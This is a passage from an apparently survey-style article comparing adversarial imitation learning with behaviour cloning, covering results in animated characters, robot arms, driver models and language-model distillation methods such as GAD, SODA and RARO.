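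Xu and colleagues also measured the initial reward error directly on six of the tasks. Pretraining greatly reduced it on five, from 57 to 1.5 per step for the standing walker, for example. True rewards in these tasks never exceed 1 per step, so most of the larger figure must come from the arbitrary scale of an untrained reward network. On the sixth task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the error moved further from zero, from 2.7 to −10.8, yet CoPT-AIL did particularly well. A negative error means the expert's lead over the clone is larger under the learned reward than under the true one. The theorem allows for this, but the result suggests that the reward can be useful without being accurate.

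### Expert data in policy training

Ordinary adversarial methods use the demonstrations only to train the discriminator. Hybrid inverse reinforcement learning, which Ren, Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2024, also mixes expert steps into the data used for reinforcement learning. The Q-function then learns early that the expert's states are valuable, and the policy can move towards them without first finding them by chance. Unlike FILTER, which starts episodes in the expert's states, the hybrid method doesn't need an environment that can be reset to a recorded state.

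The evidence for mixing in expert data is divided. Orsini and colleagues saw only slight gains, usually with 16 to 64 learner steps for each expert step. On Humanoid, even one expert step per 256 learner steps did significant harm. They suggest that expert data helps most when rewards are rare, whereas a discriminator scores every step. The discriminator may also have memorised the demonstrations and so rewarded those steps too highly. SQIL does well with expert data in half of every batch, but it rewards only the expert's steps.

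The disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Locomotion needs little exploration, because a walker that starts upright is already in a state that the expert visits. A maze, or the tree in which the expert always goes left, gives the learner many more chances to leave the states that the expert visits. In the CoPT-AIL experiments, the hybrid method HyPE was among the strongest earlier methods, though CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast.

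### Remaining costs

The next table sets the 2016 figures beside later ones. The tasks are Hopper and Walker unless it says otherwise.

| Method | Expert trajectories | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with TRPO, 2016 | 4 to 25, thinned out | 25 million |
| GAIL with PPO | 4, thinned out | about 10 million (one task) |
| DAC | 4, thinned out | about a tenth of GAIL's (average over tasks) |
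| GAIL with SAC | 5, complete | 1 million |
| OPT-AIL | 64 | 210,000 to 320,000 |
| MB-AIL | 64 | 60,000 to 120,000 |

The number of environment steps fell by a factor of 200 to 400 from the first row to the last, but this overstates the progress. MB-AIL used 25 to 50 times fewer steps than the 3 million reported for later versions of GAIL. It also had many more demonstrations than the smallest datasets of 2016, so part of the reduction came from using more of the expert's time.

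On a machine that takes 20 actions per second, 25 million steps would take about two weeks, one million about 14 hours, and 60,000 about 50 minutes. Fifty minutes is short enough to try on a physical robot, if the robot can survive the falls of a half-trained policy. But that is the time for a single run with good settings already known. Trying 13 settings, as Orsini and colleagues did for the scores they reported, would take 780,000 steps.

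The methods that need fewer environment steps also use more computing time per step, because they replay old data or train a model. On Hopper, MB-AIL reached 96% of expert performance after 60,000 steps, compared with 79% for behaviour cloning with the same 64 demonstrations.

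## Evidence from robots, animated characters and driving

Researchers have applied adversarial imitation to animated characters, robot arms and cars, but in the studies below the trial and error took place in a simulator, and any physical machine ran only the finished policy. The burden of interaction therefore depends on how fast the simulator runs and how closely it resembles the real task. These fields also differ in whether the demonstrations include the expert's actions, which behaviour cloning needs.

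### Motion capture without recorded actions

Motion capture uses cameras or sensors to record an actor's pose at each moment. It doesn't record actions, which for a simulated character would be commands to the motors at its joints. The behaviour cloning loss, −log π(a|s), can't be computed without those commands.

*AMP* (adversarial motion priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adapted GAIL to such recordings. Its discriminator compares transitions between successive states (s,s′) instead of state-action pairs. The inputs are joint rotations and velocities, the movement of the pelvis, and the positions of hands and feet. Some recorded transitions may be physically impossible for the character because its body differs from the actor's, but the discriminator can still reward similar transitions.

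AMP's discriminator learns by squared error to give a score of 1 to recorded transitions and −1 to the character's. For a score d, the reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25(d−1)²),

which is 1 at d = 1, 0.75 at d = 0 and 0 at d = −1. If the character's motion improves slightly, so that d rises from −1 to −0.9, the reward rises from 0 to about 0.10. GAIL's reward barely changes when its discriminator is that confident. Peng and colleagues chose squared error for this reason, and they found a gradient penalty on the discriminator even more important for stable training.

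For most tasks, half of the total reward came from the discriminator and half from a hand-written task reward, for example for moving in a given direction at a given speed. This goes beyond pure imitation, but it lets the character do things that no recording shows. In one test, the recordings showed walking and punching only separately, and the character learned to walk up to a target and punch it. In another, it had to match target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. It earned 0.90 of the maximum task return with 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running from eight actors, but only 0.46 with just walking clips, because it never ran.

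Each policy took 100 to 300 million samples to train, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. At the policy's rate of 30 decisions per second, that is 5 to 17 weeks of continuous movement. This is practical in animation because animators can wait a few days for a simulator and falls do no damage to a simulated character. Peng and colleagues also started episodes in poses drawn from the recordings, the same resource that FILTER uses, and ended most episodes when any body part except the feet touched the ground.

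They compared AMP with motion tracking, which rewards the character for staying close to a chosen clip at each moment. Tracking also uses reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares two ways of using environment interaction and does not test cloning. In tests on 20 single clips without a task reward, tracking had the lower average joint error on 18. The errors for tracking and AMP were 1.8 and 3.0 centimetres for walking, and 7.6 and 15.0 centimetres for a back-flip. However, AMP needs no hand-designed error measure and no planner to choose the clip, which matters more when there are dozens of clips.

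When trained to do a front-flip, AMP's character learned to shuffle forward without flipping, which Peng and colleagues describe as a local optimum. Survival bias probably contributed, since AMP's reward is never negative and a failed flip ends the episode. Peng and colleagues also report mode collapse, in which policies copy only a few of the behaviours in a large dataset.

Training on observed states can also produce policies for physical machines. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that EF-GAIfO, another 2026 method, imitates demonstrators whose bodies differ from the learner's, and that its developers tested simulation-trained policies on a real robot. Falls during training still happen in simulation, but a policy can exploit simulator errors that don't exist on the real machine.

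### Why robot arms usually learn by cloning

A person can demonstrate a task by steering a robot arm by remote control while the system records the commands, which are the actions that cloning needs. Practising on the real robot takes a lot of work, partly because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. Simulation helps less than it does with walking, because manipulation often depends on friction and contact between parts, which are hard to simulate accurately. When a cloned policy fails in some situation, people usually record more demonstrations of that situation.

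Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* that recent successes with cloning include the RT-X models, which were trained on at least 130,000 demonstrations. The more recent vision-language-action models are also large networks. They take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions, and are usually trained on demonstrations with supervised learning.

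Other improvements come from changing the form of the policy. Diffusion Policy, which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates actions the way diffusion models generate images. Training adds random noise to a recorded sequence of actions and fits a network to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the recent observations. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, so training is still cloning and needs no interaction with the environment. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in 50 or 100 small steps to produce a sequence of actions.

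If an expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, Diffusion Policy can go to either side, depending on the noise it starts from, and seldom ends up in between. The theory of continuous actions described earlier also suggests that a more sophisticated policy can limit compounding error.

The Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) also predicts several actions at a time. A policy that predicts four actions at once makes 100 decisions in a 400-step task instead of 400, but the robot reacts more slowly to surprises.

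### A test with two arms

Drolet and colleagues compared these cloning methods with GAIL on a simulated assembly task. Two robot arms had to pick up an adapter with four holes and fit it over four pegs, with about 1 millimetre of tolerance. The policies received 36 numbers describing the arms' positions and the forces on the grippers, but no camera images.

The original demonstrations contained only the paths of the arms. Drolet and colleagues used a feedback controller to follow each path and a second scripted controller for the insertion, and recorded the commands. Cloning can therefore use recordings of poses alone if a controller can already follow them. This is realistic for an arm moving through free space, but for a simulated body doing a back-flip, such a controller would first have to be trained with reinforcement learning.

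Success percentages appear only in a chart. The table shows normalised rewards, which depend mostly on success because a correct insertion earns a large bonus. Each score is the average over ten trained policies.

| Method | No noise, 50 demonstrations | No noise, 200 | High noise, 50 | High noise, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.36 | 0.43 | −2.43 | −0.55 |
| Implicit cloning | 0.39 | 0.40 | −3.14 | −2.46 |
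| ACT | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GAIL | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Scripted expert | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Without noise, plain cloning with 200 demonstrations did as well as GAIL. When the experimenters distorted the observations and actions, plain cloning failed, while GAIL, ACT and Diffusion Policy did equally well. Of these three, only GAIL interacted with the environment, so interaction was not needed to handle the distortion.

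Implicit cloning helps explain why. It trains a network to score actions and then picks the best one, so it can also represent an expert with several ways of acting, yet it did worst under noise. Unlike implicit cloning, ACT and Diffusion Policy use a short history of observations and plan several actions ahead. Drolet and colleagues found that adding both features to plain cloning could improve it in noisy environments. A history of observations helps a policy estimate how noise is distorting its input. Much of GAIL's lead over plain cloning was therefore due to plain cloning's policy design, and interaction was only one possible remedy.

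GAIL needed 128,000 training episodes per policy, which took about two days, whereas other methods reached suitable results in hours or less. At 30 seconds per episode, a physical robot would have to run continuously for more than six weeks to complete that many. The experiment used GAIL with TRPO, which is close to the 2016 original, and an off-policy version might have needed far fewer episodes.

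Tuning was the larger problem for GAIL. Drolet and colleagues took the best settings for each method, shifted them by 15% in various combinations, and retrained with 200 demonstrations and no noise. On a separately normalised scale, plain behaviour cloning scored 0.35, Diffusion Policy 0.33, ACT 0.30 and GAIL −1.35. Drolet and colleagues say that a longer time limit would have improved GAIL's score. They also used the true reward to choose every method's settings and when to stop training, which most helps methods that are sensitive to their settings.

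In the noiseless adapter-insertion task with 200 demonstrations, GAIL, Diffusion Policy and plain behaviour cloning earned the highest rewards, but their state-action distributions were the farthest from the expert's by one standard measure, the Wasserstein distance. This complicates the case for matching distributions, because it shows that a policy can insert the adapter well without moving as the expert does.

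### A diffusion model as the discriminator

The success of diffusion models in cloning led other researchers to bring them into adversarial training. DRAIL, by Lai, Wang and colleagues, in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, uses one as the discriminator and keeps an ordinary policy. The network receives a state-action pair with added noise, and it predicts the noise twice, once with a label for the expert and once with a label for the learner. If L_E and L_π are the two squared errors, the discriminator's output is

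D = 1 / (1 + exp(L_E − L_π)).

A state-action pair that resembles the expert's behaviour has a small denoising error under the expert's label. If the error is 0.2 under the expert's label (L_E) and 1.2 under the agent's label (L_π), the discriminator's output, D, is 0.73. DRAIL uses the AIRL reward, log D − log(1−D), which simplifies to L_π − L_E, or 1.0 in this example. It estimates each error from a single random noise level, because running the full denoising process for tens of millions of steps would take too long. In a one-dimensional test, this reward fell gradually away from the expert's data, whereas GAIL's discriminator overfitted and gave little guidance there.

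Lai and colleagues tested DRAIL on six simulated tasks. In several, they varied how far the starting conditions spread beyond those in the demonstrations. The table gives success rates for a robot arm pushing a block, a robotic hand turning one, and a four-legged figure walking to a target. For the arm and the hand, "2×" means the starting conditions varied twice as much as in the demonstrations.

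| Task | Cloning | Diffusion Policy | GAIL | DRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, 1× | 96% | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Pushing, 1.5× | 82% | 89% | 34% | 96% |
| Pushing, 2× | 64% | 79% | 17% | 99% |
| Turning, 1× | 94% | 95% | 73% | 98% |
| Turning, 2× | 85% | 93% | 43% | 93% |
| Walking to target, no added noise | 96% | 95% | 77% | 83% |
| Walking to target, noise of 0.05 | 17% | 21% | 30% | 30% |

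When the learner started from situations like the expert's, cloning was about as good as DRAIL at pushing and better at walking to a target. As the starting conditions became more varied, cloning got worse and DRAIL usually overtook it. DRAIL could practise from starts that the expert never demonstrated, while the cloned policies had to extrapolate. This is a benefit of interaction, but a few new demonstrations from those starts might also have helped cloning catch up, and nobody tested that. GAIL also practised in the more varied conditions, but it mostly did much worse than cloning, and its results varied widely between training runs.

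The amount of data had a similar effect. With five complete trajectories on a simulated walker, plain behaviour cloning scored 5,431 and DRAIL scored 5,381, compared with 5,637 for the expert. With one trajectory, cloning's score fell to 3,055 and varied widely between runs, while DRAIL's fell to 4,960.

The Diffusion Policy baseline is weaker evidence than its name suggests. Lai and colleagues describe it as predicting an action from the current state, without the history and action sequences that seem to have mattered in the two-arm test. They also tuned all the methods themselves, keeping the plain behaviour cloning network small to limit overfitting but giving Diffusion Policy a deeper one because that performed better.

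### A diffusion model as the policy

DPAIL, by Choi, Jeong and colleagues, in *DPAIL*, makes the policy itself a diffusion model. This creates a difficulty, since the usual reinforcement learning updates need the probability of each action, and a diffusion model's probabilities are too expensive to compute exactly. DPAIL avoids these updates by building the discriminator out of two policies. For a trajectory τ, let p_old(τ) be its probability under the policy that collected the latest data and p_new(τ) its probability under a new one. The discriminator is

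D(τ) = p_new(τ) / [p_new(τ) + p_old(τ)].

Training adjusts only the new policy, so that the discriminator D separates the expert's trajectories from the old policy's. D is ideal when p_new equals the expert's probability, so the best new policy is the expert's. Once D is trained, the new policy can collect the next batch without a reward or a separate policy update. This construction comes from ASAF, a 2020 method by Paul Barde and colleagues. Choi and colleagues replaced the exact probabilities with a bound that depends only on how well the old and new networks predict added noise.

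DPAIL still has to run each new policy in the environment. Its tests used simulated locomotion and mazes, but no robot arm. The demonstrations deliberately mixed several behaviours, such as running forwards and backwards. In the table, a score of 1 means expert performance in the direction the policy handled best, or success in every maze episode. The step counts are the steps per round multiplied by the number of rounds.

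| Task | Plain cloning | Diffusion cloning | GAIL | DPAIL | Steps, GAIL | Steps, DPAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 directions | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 10 million | 2 million |
| Walker2d, 2 directions | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 10 million | 2 million |
| Ant, 4 directions | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 500 million | 2 million |
| Ant, 8 targets | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 30 million | 2 million |
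| Medium maze, 3 goals | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Large maze, 5 goals | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 million | 1 million |

Diffusion cloning and DPAIL used the same network design, number of denoising steps and demonstrations, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of interaction than most experiments in this field. DPAIL's gain over diffusion cloning was negligible on HalfCheetah, small in the mazes and on Ant with four directions, and large on Ant with eight targets, where the score tripled. When Choi and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations on the four-direction task, DPAIL scored higher with few demonstrations, but diffusion cloning was about level with it by 20 trajectories.

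Changing the policy class often made a bigger difference than adding interaction. Without any interaction, it raised cloning's average score over the six tasks from 0.34 to 0.69, slightly above GAIL's 0.66. Adding interaction with DPAIL then raised the score to 0.83. GAIL used a single bell curve for its actions, which is poorly suited to demonstrations with conflicting directions. On HalfCheetah it ran in only one direction, while diffusion cloning and DPAIL reproduced both. The gap between the policy classes would probably be smaller on demonstrations of a single behaviour.

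### A discriminator reward for a vision-language-action model

Zhu and Wang's method, trajectory-only adversarial distillation (TAD), applies adversarial imitation to a 7-billion-parameter model. The student is a version of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, that has already had supervised training on other demonstrations. The expert is a teacher model with the same architecture, which reinforcement learning had already improved. Someone who can use the teacher only through an interface may see its actions but not the probabilities it gives to different actions, so TAD uses a fixed set of 1,280 teacher episodes and never queries the teacher again.

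The discriminator receives only the positions of the robot's eight joints at a single moment, while the student is given images and an instruction. After each batch of episodes, TAD compares each episode's total AIRL reward with those of other episodes of the same task, and makes the actions from episodes with higher totals more probable.

The test was one simulated task, in which an arm picks up an object and puts it on a plate. Each training round used 256 episodes of 80 steps. The table also includes a method that queries the expert throughout training, by having the teacher score the student's actions.

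| Policy | Training episodes in the simulator | Success at some point | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before TAD | none | 26.2% | 20.3% |
| TAD, 150 rounds | 38,400 | 68.8% | 46.5% |
| TAD, 300 rounds | 76,800 | 76.6% | 58.6% |
| Student with teacher scores | 15,360 | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Teacher | – | 93.8% | 77.3% |

In this experiment, training with a discriminator instead of the teacher's scores took five times as many episodes and gave a slightly worse result. The full run of TAD used about 6.1 million environment steps. A physical arm taking five steps per second would need two weeks of continuous running, plus the time to put the object back 76,800 times. A run this long is practical in a simulator that runs 64 copies of the task at once on graphics processors.

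Zhu and Wang acknowledge that they did not clone the teacher's episodes, so it is unknown what the interaction added over cloning. Some of the gain may come from seeing a better expert, because the student started at 26.2% after supervised training on a different dataset. The obvious missing baseline is to fine-tune the student on the actions in those 1,280 episodes, which would require no interaction.

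In one of their early failed attempts, the discriminator took joint positions and actions as input and classified 99.8% of its examples correctly, while the student stayed at about 25%. In another run, success peaked at 42% during training even though the rewards were random noise. That peak came from the student's randomised training episodes, so it isn't comparable with the final tests, but it shows that a brief high in a noisy training curve can be misleading. The student made progress only after the experimenters raised the policy's learning rate, and they did not repeat the successful run with other random seeds.

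The joint positions also contain no information about the object, so the discriminator cannot detect whether it is on the plate. In one test episode the student placed the object correctly, picked it up again and took it away.

### Models of human drivers

Companies test self-driving software in simulated traffic, which is useful only if the other cars behave as people do. Resembling human drivers, mistakes included, is therefore the goal in itself. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) used 45 minutes of recorded traffic on a highway in Los Angeles. The recordings contain each car's path but no pedal or steering measurements, so the acceleration and turn rate that a clone learns to copy are estimates.

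To train and test a policy, the simulator replays the recorded traffic and lets the policy drive one of the cars. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used both cloning and GAIL to train two kinds of network, one with a memory of earlier observations and one without. Because both methods used the same data and similar networks, differences in architecture cannot explain the result, but differences in tuning effort could.

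In the driving experiments, cloned policies initially kept cars about as close to the real drivers' positions as GAIL did, but their errors built up as the drive went on. GAIL's cars also collided less and spent less time off the road. Only GAIL's policies and a hand-written controller stayed on the road for long stretches. Memory improved GAIL but generally didn't help cloning, so a lack of memory did not explain the cloned policies' drift. On hard braking, GAIL's policy with memory was further from human behaviour because it rarely took extreme actions.

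The hand-written controller should never hit anything, yet it collided about as often as the GAIL policy with memory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this happened because the replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does. If the simulated car brakes a little earlier than the original driver did, it may be hit from behind. Time off the road doesn't depend on other cars in this way, so it is better evidence for GAIL than the collision rate.

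The same weakness affects training. A policy trained among replayed cars got rapidly worse when it controlled many cars at once, because it had never trained in traffic that responded to it. Interaction corrects covariate shift only for situations that the simulator can produce. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore trained one shared policy on a growing number of cars, up to 100, and its performance declined much more slowly as it controlled more of the traffic. That training used about 18 million observation-action pairs but fewer simulator steps, because each step supplied one pair for every controlled car.

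They then added penalties for collisions, leaving the road and hard braking, and all three became rarer. The policies also stayed closer to the recorded positions, which the penalties did not directly reward. But the penalties add knowledge that the cloned policies never received, so this version is not a fair comparison of the two imitation methods.

In 2022, researchers at Waymo, the driverless car company, applied adversarial imitation to driving on dense city streets, using recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They used a model-based form of GAIL, in which the discriminator's gradient passes through a model of the car's motion to train the policy, much as a discriminator's gradient trains an image generator. Training again took place in simulation. They found it important to combine the adversarial loss with a cloning loss, as Jena and colleagues had found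 on simpler tasks.

Matching a particular driver's style is a separate problem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this on a simulated oval track with four types of driver, from passive to aggressive. They report that GAIL matched the driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average driver. A supervised model, trained without a simulator and first given an example of the driver's behaviour, stayed close to the right speed for much longer but ran off the road. A version of GAIL that was also given an example first had the lowest errors over 30 seconds.

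## Evidence from language models

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning on text written by a person or a stronger model minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded tokens, so it is behaviour cloning. Developers often train a small model (the student) this way on the responses of a larger one (the teacher), which they call distillation. Covariate shift in language models is called exposure bias. It arises because the student continues the teacher's text during training but has to continue its own text, including any errors, when it is used.

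For a language model, interacting with the environment means generating text. The dynamics are known and deterministic, since choosing a token adds it to the end of the text. Nothing can break, and the learner can return to any earlier state by copying the text up to that point, so a trial requires only computing time. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) measured that time on the T5 family of models in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. On the smallest model they timed, a cloning update took 189 milliseconds, while a GAIL update took 451 and generating a batch of text took another 443. A round of GAIL therefore took nearly five times as long as a round of cloning. It took about three times as long on the largest model, though its batches were also bigger.

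In the two-step example from the theory, known dynamics helped because the right action led back to familiar states. Text generation offers less opportunity to return to such states, because a wrong token stays in the text and no later state is identical to one of the teacher's. Wulfmeier and colleagues give this as the reason interaction added little in their experiments. A discriminator can still help if it generalises and scores a text that recovers sensibly from an error above one that doesn't. SequenceMatch, a method by Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon, instead changes the task by giving the model an extra action to delete a token.

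### Inverse reinforcement learning on fixed text

Wulfmeier and colleagues could stabilise GAIL on T5 only by starting from a cloned model and adding further loss terms, including the cloning loss. On PaLM 2, a newer model, it remained very hard to stabilise. Their main results come from a version of IQ-Learn that needs no generation at all. Its loss for a recorded token is

−log π(a|s) + λ [log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²,

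where s′ is the text with the token added. The first term is the cloning loss. The bracket is the reward that IQ-Learn's Q-function implies for the token, with Q(s,a) written as log π(a|s) + V(s). Setting λ to zero gives plain cloning, and a larger λ keeps the implied rewards small, which ties the network's output at each token to its output at the next.

On summarisation, translation and school mathematics, this IQ-Learn loss did as well as cloning or slightly better, and it produced more varied text. Cloning overfitted on the smallest summarisation datasets, while IQ-Learn did not. The result is similar to that of ValueDICE, an offline method that outperformed cloning largely because of regularisation, but here the regulariser is explicit in the formula. When the smallest model also trained on some text it had generated for the mathematics task, its outputs became more varied but its accuracy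 barely rose.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial imitation to larger models with Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which returns text but not its probabilities. They collected its responses to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real chatbot conversations. Training has four steps.

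1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, and train the discriminator on the same prompts.
2. Have the student write eight responses to each prompt.
3. Score each response with the discriminator, and make those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less.
4. Update the discriminator to score the teacher's response above the student's, then return to the second step.

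The discriminator is a copy of the student with an added output that gives a complete response one score, d. Its loss is

−log σ(d_T − d_S), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)),

where d_T and d_S are the scores of the teacher's and the student's response to the same prompt. If the teacher's response scores 2 and the student's 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, it is 1.31. Comparing two responses in this way worked better than classifying each one separately, as GAIL does.

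The third step uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the group's mean from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The survival bias of step-by-step rewards does not arise, because each response gets a single reward whatever its length and adding a constant to every score does not change the normalised scores.

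GPT-4o graded the students' responses against its own, with a score of 50 meaning equally good. The table gives the scores on held-out LMSYS prompts and the average score over three test sets from other sources.

| Student | LMSYS: before | Fine-tuning | GAD | Other sets: before | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
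| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD beat plain fine-tuning in every comparison, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. If GPT-4o gives its own answer 8 out of 10, the largest student's rise from 50.6 to 52.1 corresponds to a rise from about 8.2 to 8.7. The teacher itself scored 51.7 on LMSYS, less than this student, so the scale is a poor guide to differences near the top. Length may also have helped GAD, because GPT-4o was asked to reward detail and the largest GAD student averaged 439 tokens per response on LMSYS, against 319 for the fine-tuned student and 329 for the teacher. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which saved version of each model to report.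 Their human evaluation is better evidence. In almost all comparisons, annotators preferred the GAD response more than half the time and the rival's less than 30% of the time.

Pretraining the discriminator as well as the student improved results, as it did for CoPT-AIL in simulated control. Without a discriminator warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.0 on LMSYS, slightly below plain fine-tuning.

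Training GAD's largest student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors. Two passes through 200,000 prompts, with eight responses to each prompt per pass, produce 3.2 million responses, or over a billion tokens at their typical length, while Ho and Ermon's simulated walker took 25 million steps. Interaction on GAD's scale is practical only because each step takes so little compute.

### One snapshot of the student's own text

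Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, tried to get most of GAD's gain without a discriminator. They reason that a small model's responses are nearly always worse than GPT-5's, so nobody needs to score them. The student writes one response to each prompt before any training, and this set never changes. After fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, the student trains on pairs of responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

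−log σ(β [log (π(y_T)/π_w(y_T)) − log (π(y_S)/π_w(y_S))]).

y_T is the teacher's response, y_S is the student's old response, π_w is the fine-tuned student at the start of this stage, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the teacher's response becomes more probable, and the student's old response less probable, than at the start of the stage. Like DPAIL, the method builds its discriminator from two policies.

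SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.9 points. Training a student with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s took about 4 hours with SODA, against about 40 with GAD, and used 27% less memory. These reductions are credible because SODA generates a sixteenth as many responses and trains no second network. The lead in quality is less certain because Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, and their own students always output the most probable token, whereas the GAD students sampled more randomly. They also acknowledge that the method's central assumption weakens as a student approaches its teacher's ability.

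### A reward that moves with the student

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, kept the adversarial training and looked for the source of its instability. They prove that the ideal score for a response y to a prompt x is

log [τ(y|x)/π(y|x)] + c(x),

where τ is the teacher's distribution and π the student's. GRPO's subtraction removes c(x). What remains is AIRL's reward, applied to complete responses, and it changes whenever the student does.

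In their example, the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another kind 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal discriminator scores for the two answers then differ by log 16, or 2.77. If half of the discriminator's batch instead comes from recent versions of the student that gave each answer half the time, the difference falls to 2.01. The teacher's more common answer still scores higher, but one unusual batch of responses has less effect on the reward.

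Their method therefore draws half of each discriminator batch from the latest 4,096 comparisons (about 16 steps), much like sampling from a replay buffer in control tasks. The student's update still uses only new responses, and the discriminator trains on no more examples than in GAD. Ma and colleagues reran GAD and fine-tuning and evaluated the results with three judges. The table gives averages over four test sets.

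| Student | Judge | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

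Adding old comparisons improved GAD in every row of the results table. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once, compared with six times for ordinary GAD. The rerun is also an outside check on GAD itself, which again beat fine-tuning on average, though the margin ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points depending on the student and the judge.

### Learning to reason from answers alone

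Many collections of expert work contain answers but not the reasoning behind them. For a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning tokens are actions that these collections don't record, just as motion capture doesn't record motor commands. Cloning this data can therefore only teach the model to answer directly.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train on such data with a method called RARO. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then gives an answer. The critic reasons about that answer and the expert's together, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy gets a full reward if the critic picks the wrong answer and a partial reward for a tie.

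They tested it on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (a broad set of mathematics problems), and poetry, scored by the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to a human original.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO, expert's answer preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
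| Reward from the probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

These leads over cloning are far larger than GAD's, but part of the difference arises because the demonstrations left out worked reasoning. DeepMath includes this reasoning, but Cai and colleagues withheld it from every method, so the obvious missing baseline is a clone trained on it. Training the student to prefer the expert's answer to its own, as DPO does, did not improve mathematics here, though it worked well for chat. This is a reason for caution about SODA, whose recipe is similar.

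Results from RARO also support Ma and colleagues' diagnosis. Half of the critic's training examples come from past answers. Without them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, because the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with an answer checker, and RARO needed more steps. RARO used 32 H100s to train the larger model, while fine-tuning used eight.

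Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested cloning more fairly by using demonstrations that include the reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, beat fine-tuning in seven of nine pairings of model and test when they picked the best of three reward designs for each pairing. It scored 85.8% against fine-tuning's 70.1% with one Qwen model on school mathematics, but 43.3% against 47.2% with Llama on a broad science test. They warn that a discriminator trained only to identify who wrote each text learns to recognise style. They therefore also label the student's reasoning as good when its final answer agrees with the expert's. This works much like an answer key, so the gains do not come purely from imitation.

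### Teachers that give feedback during training

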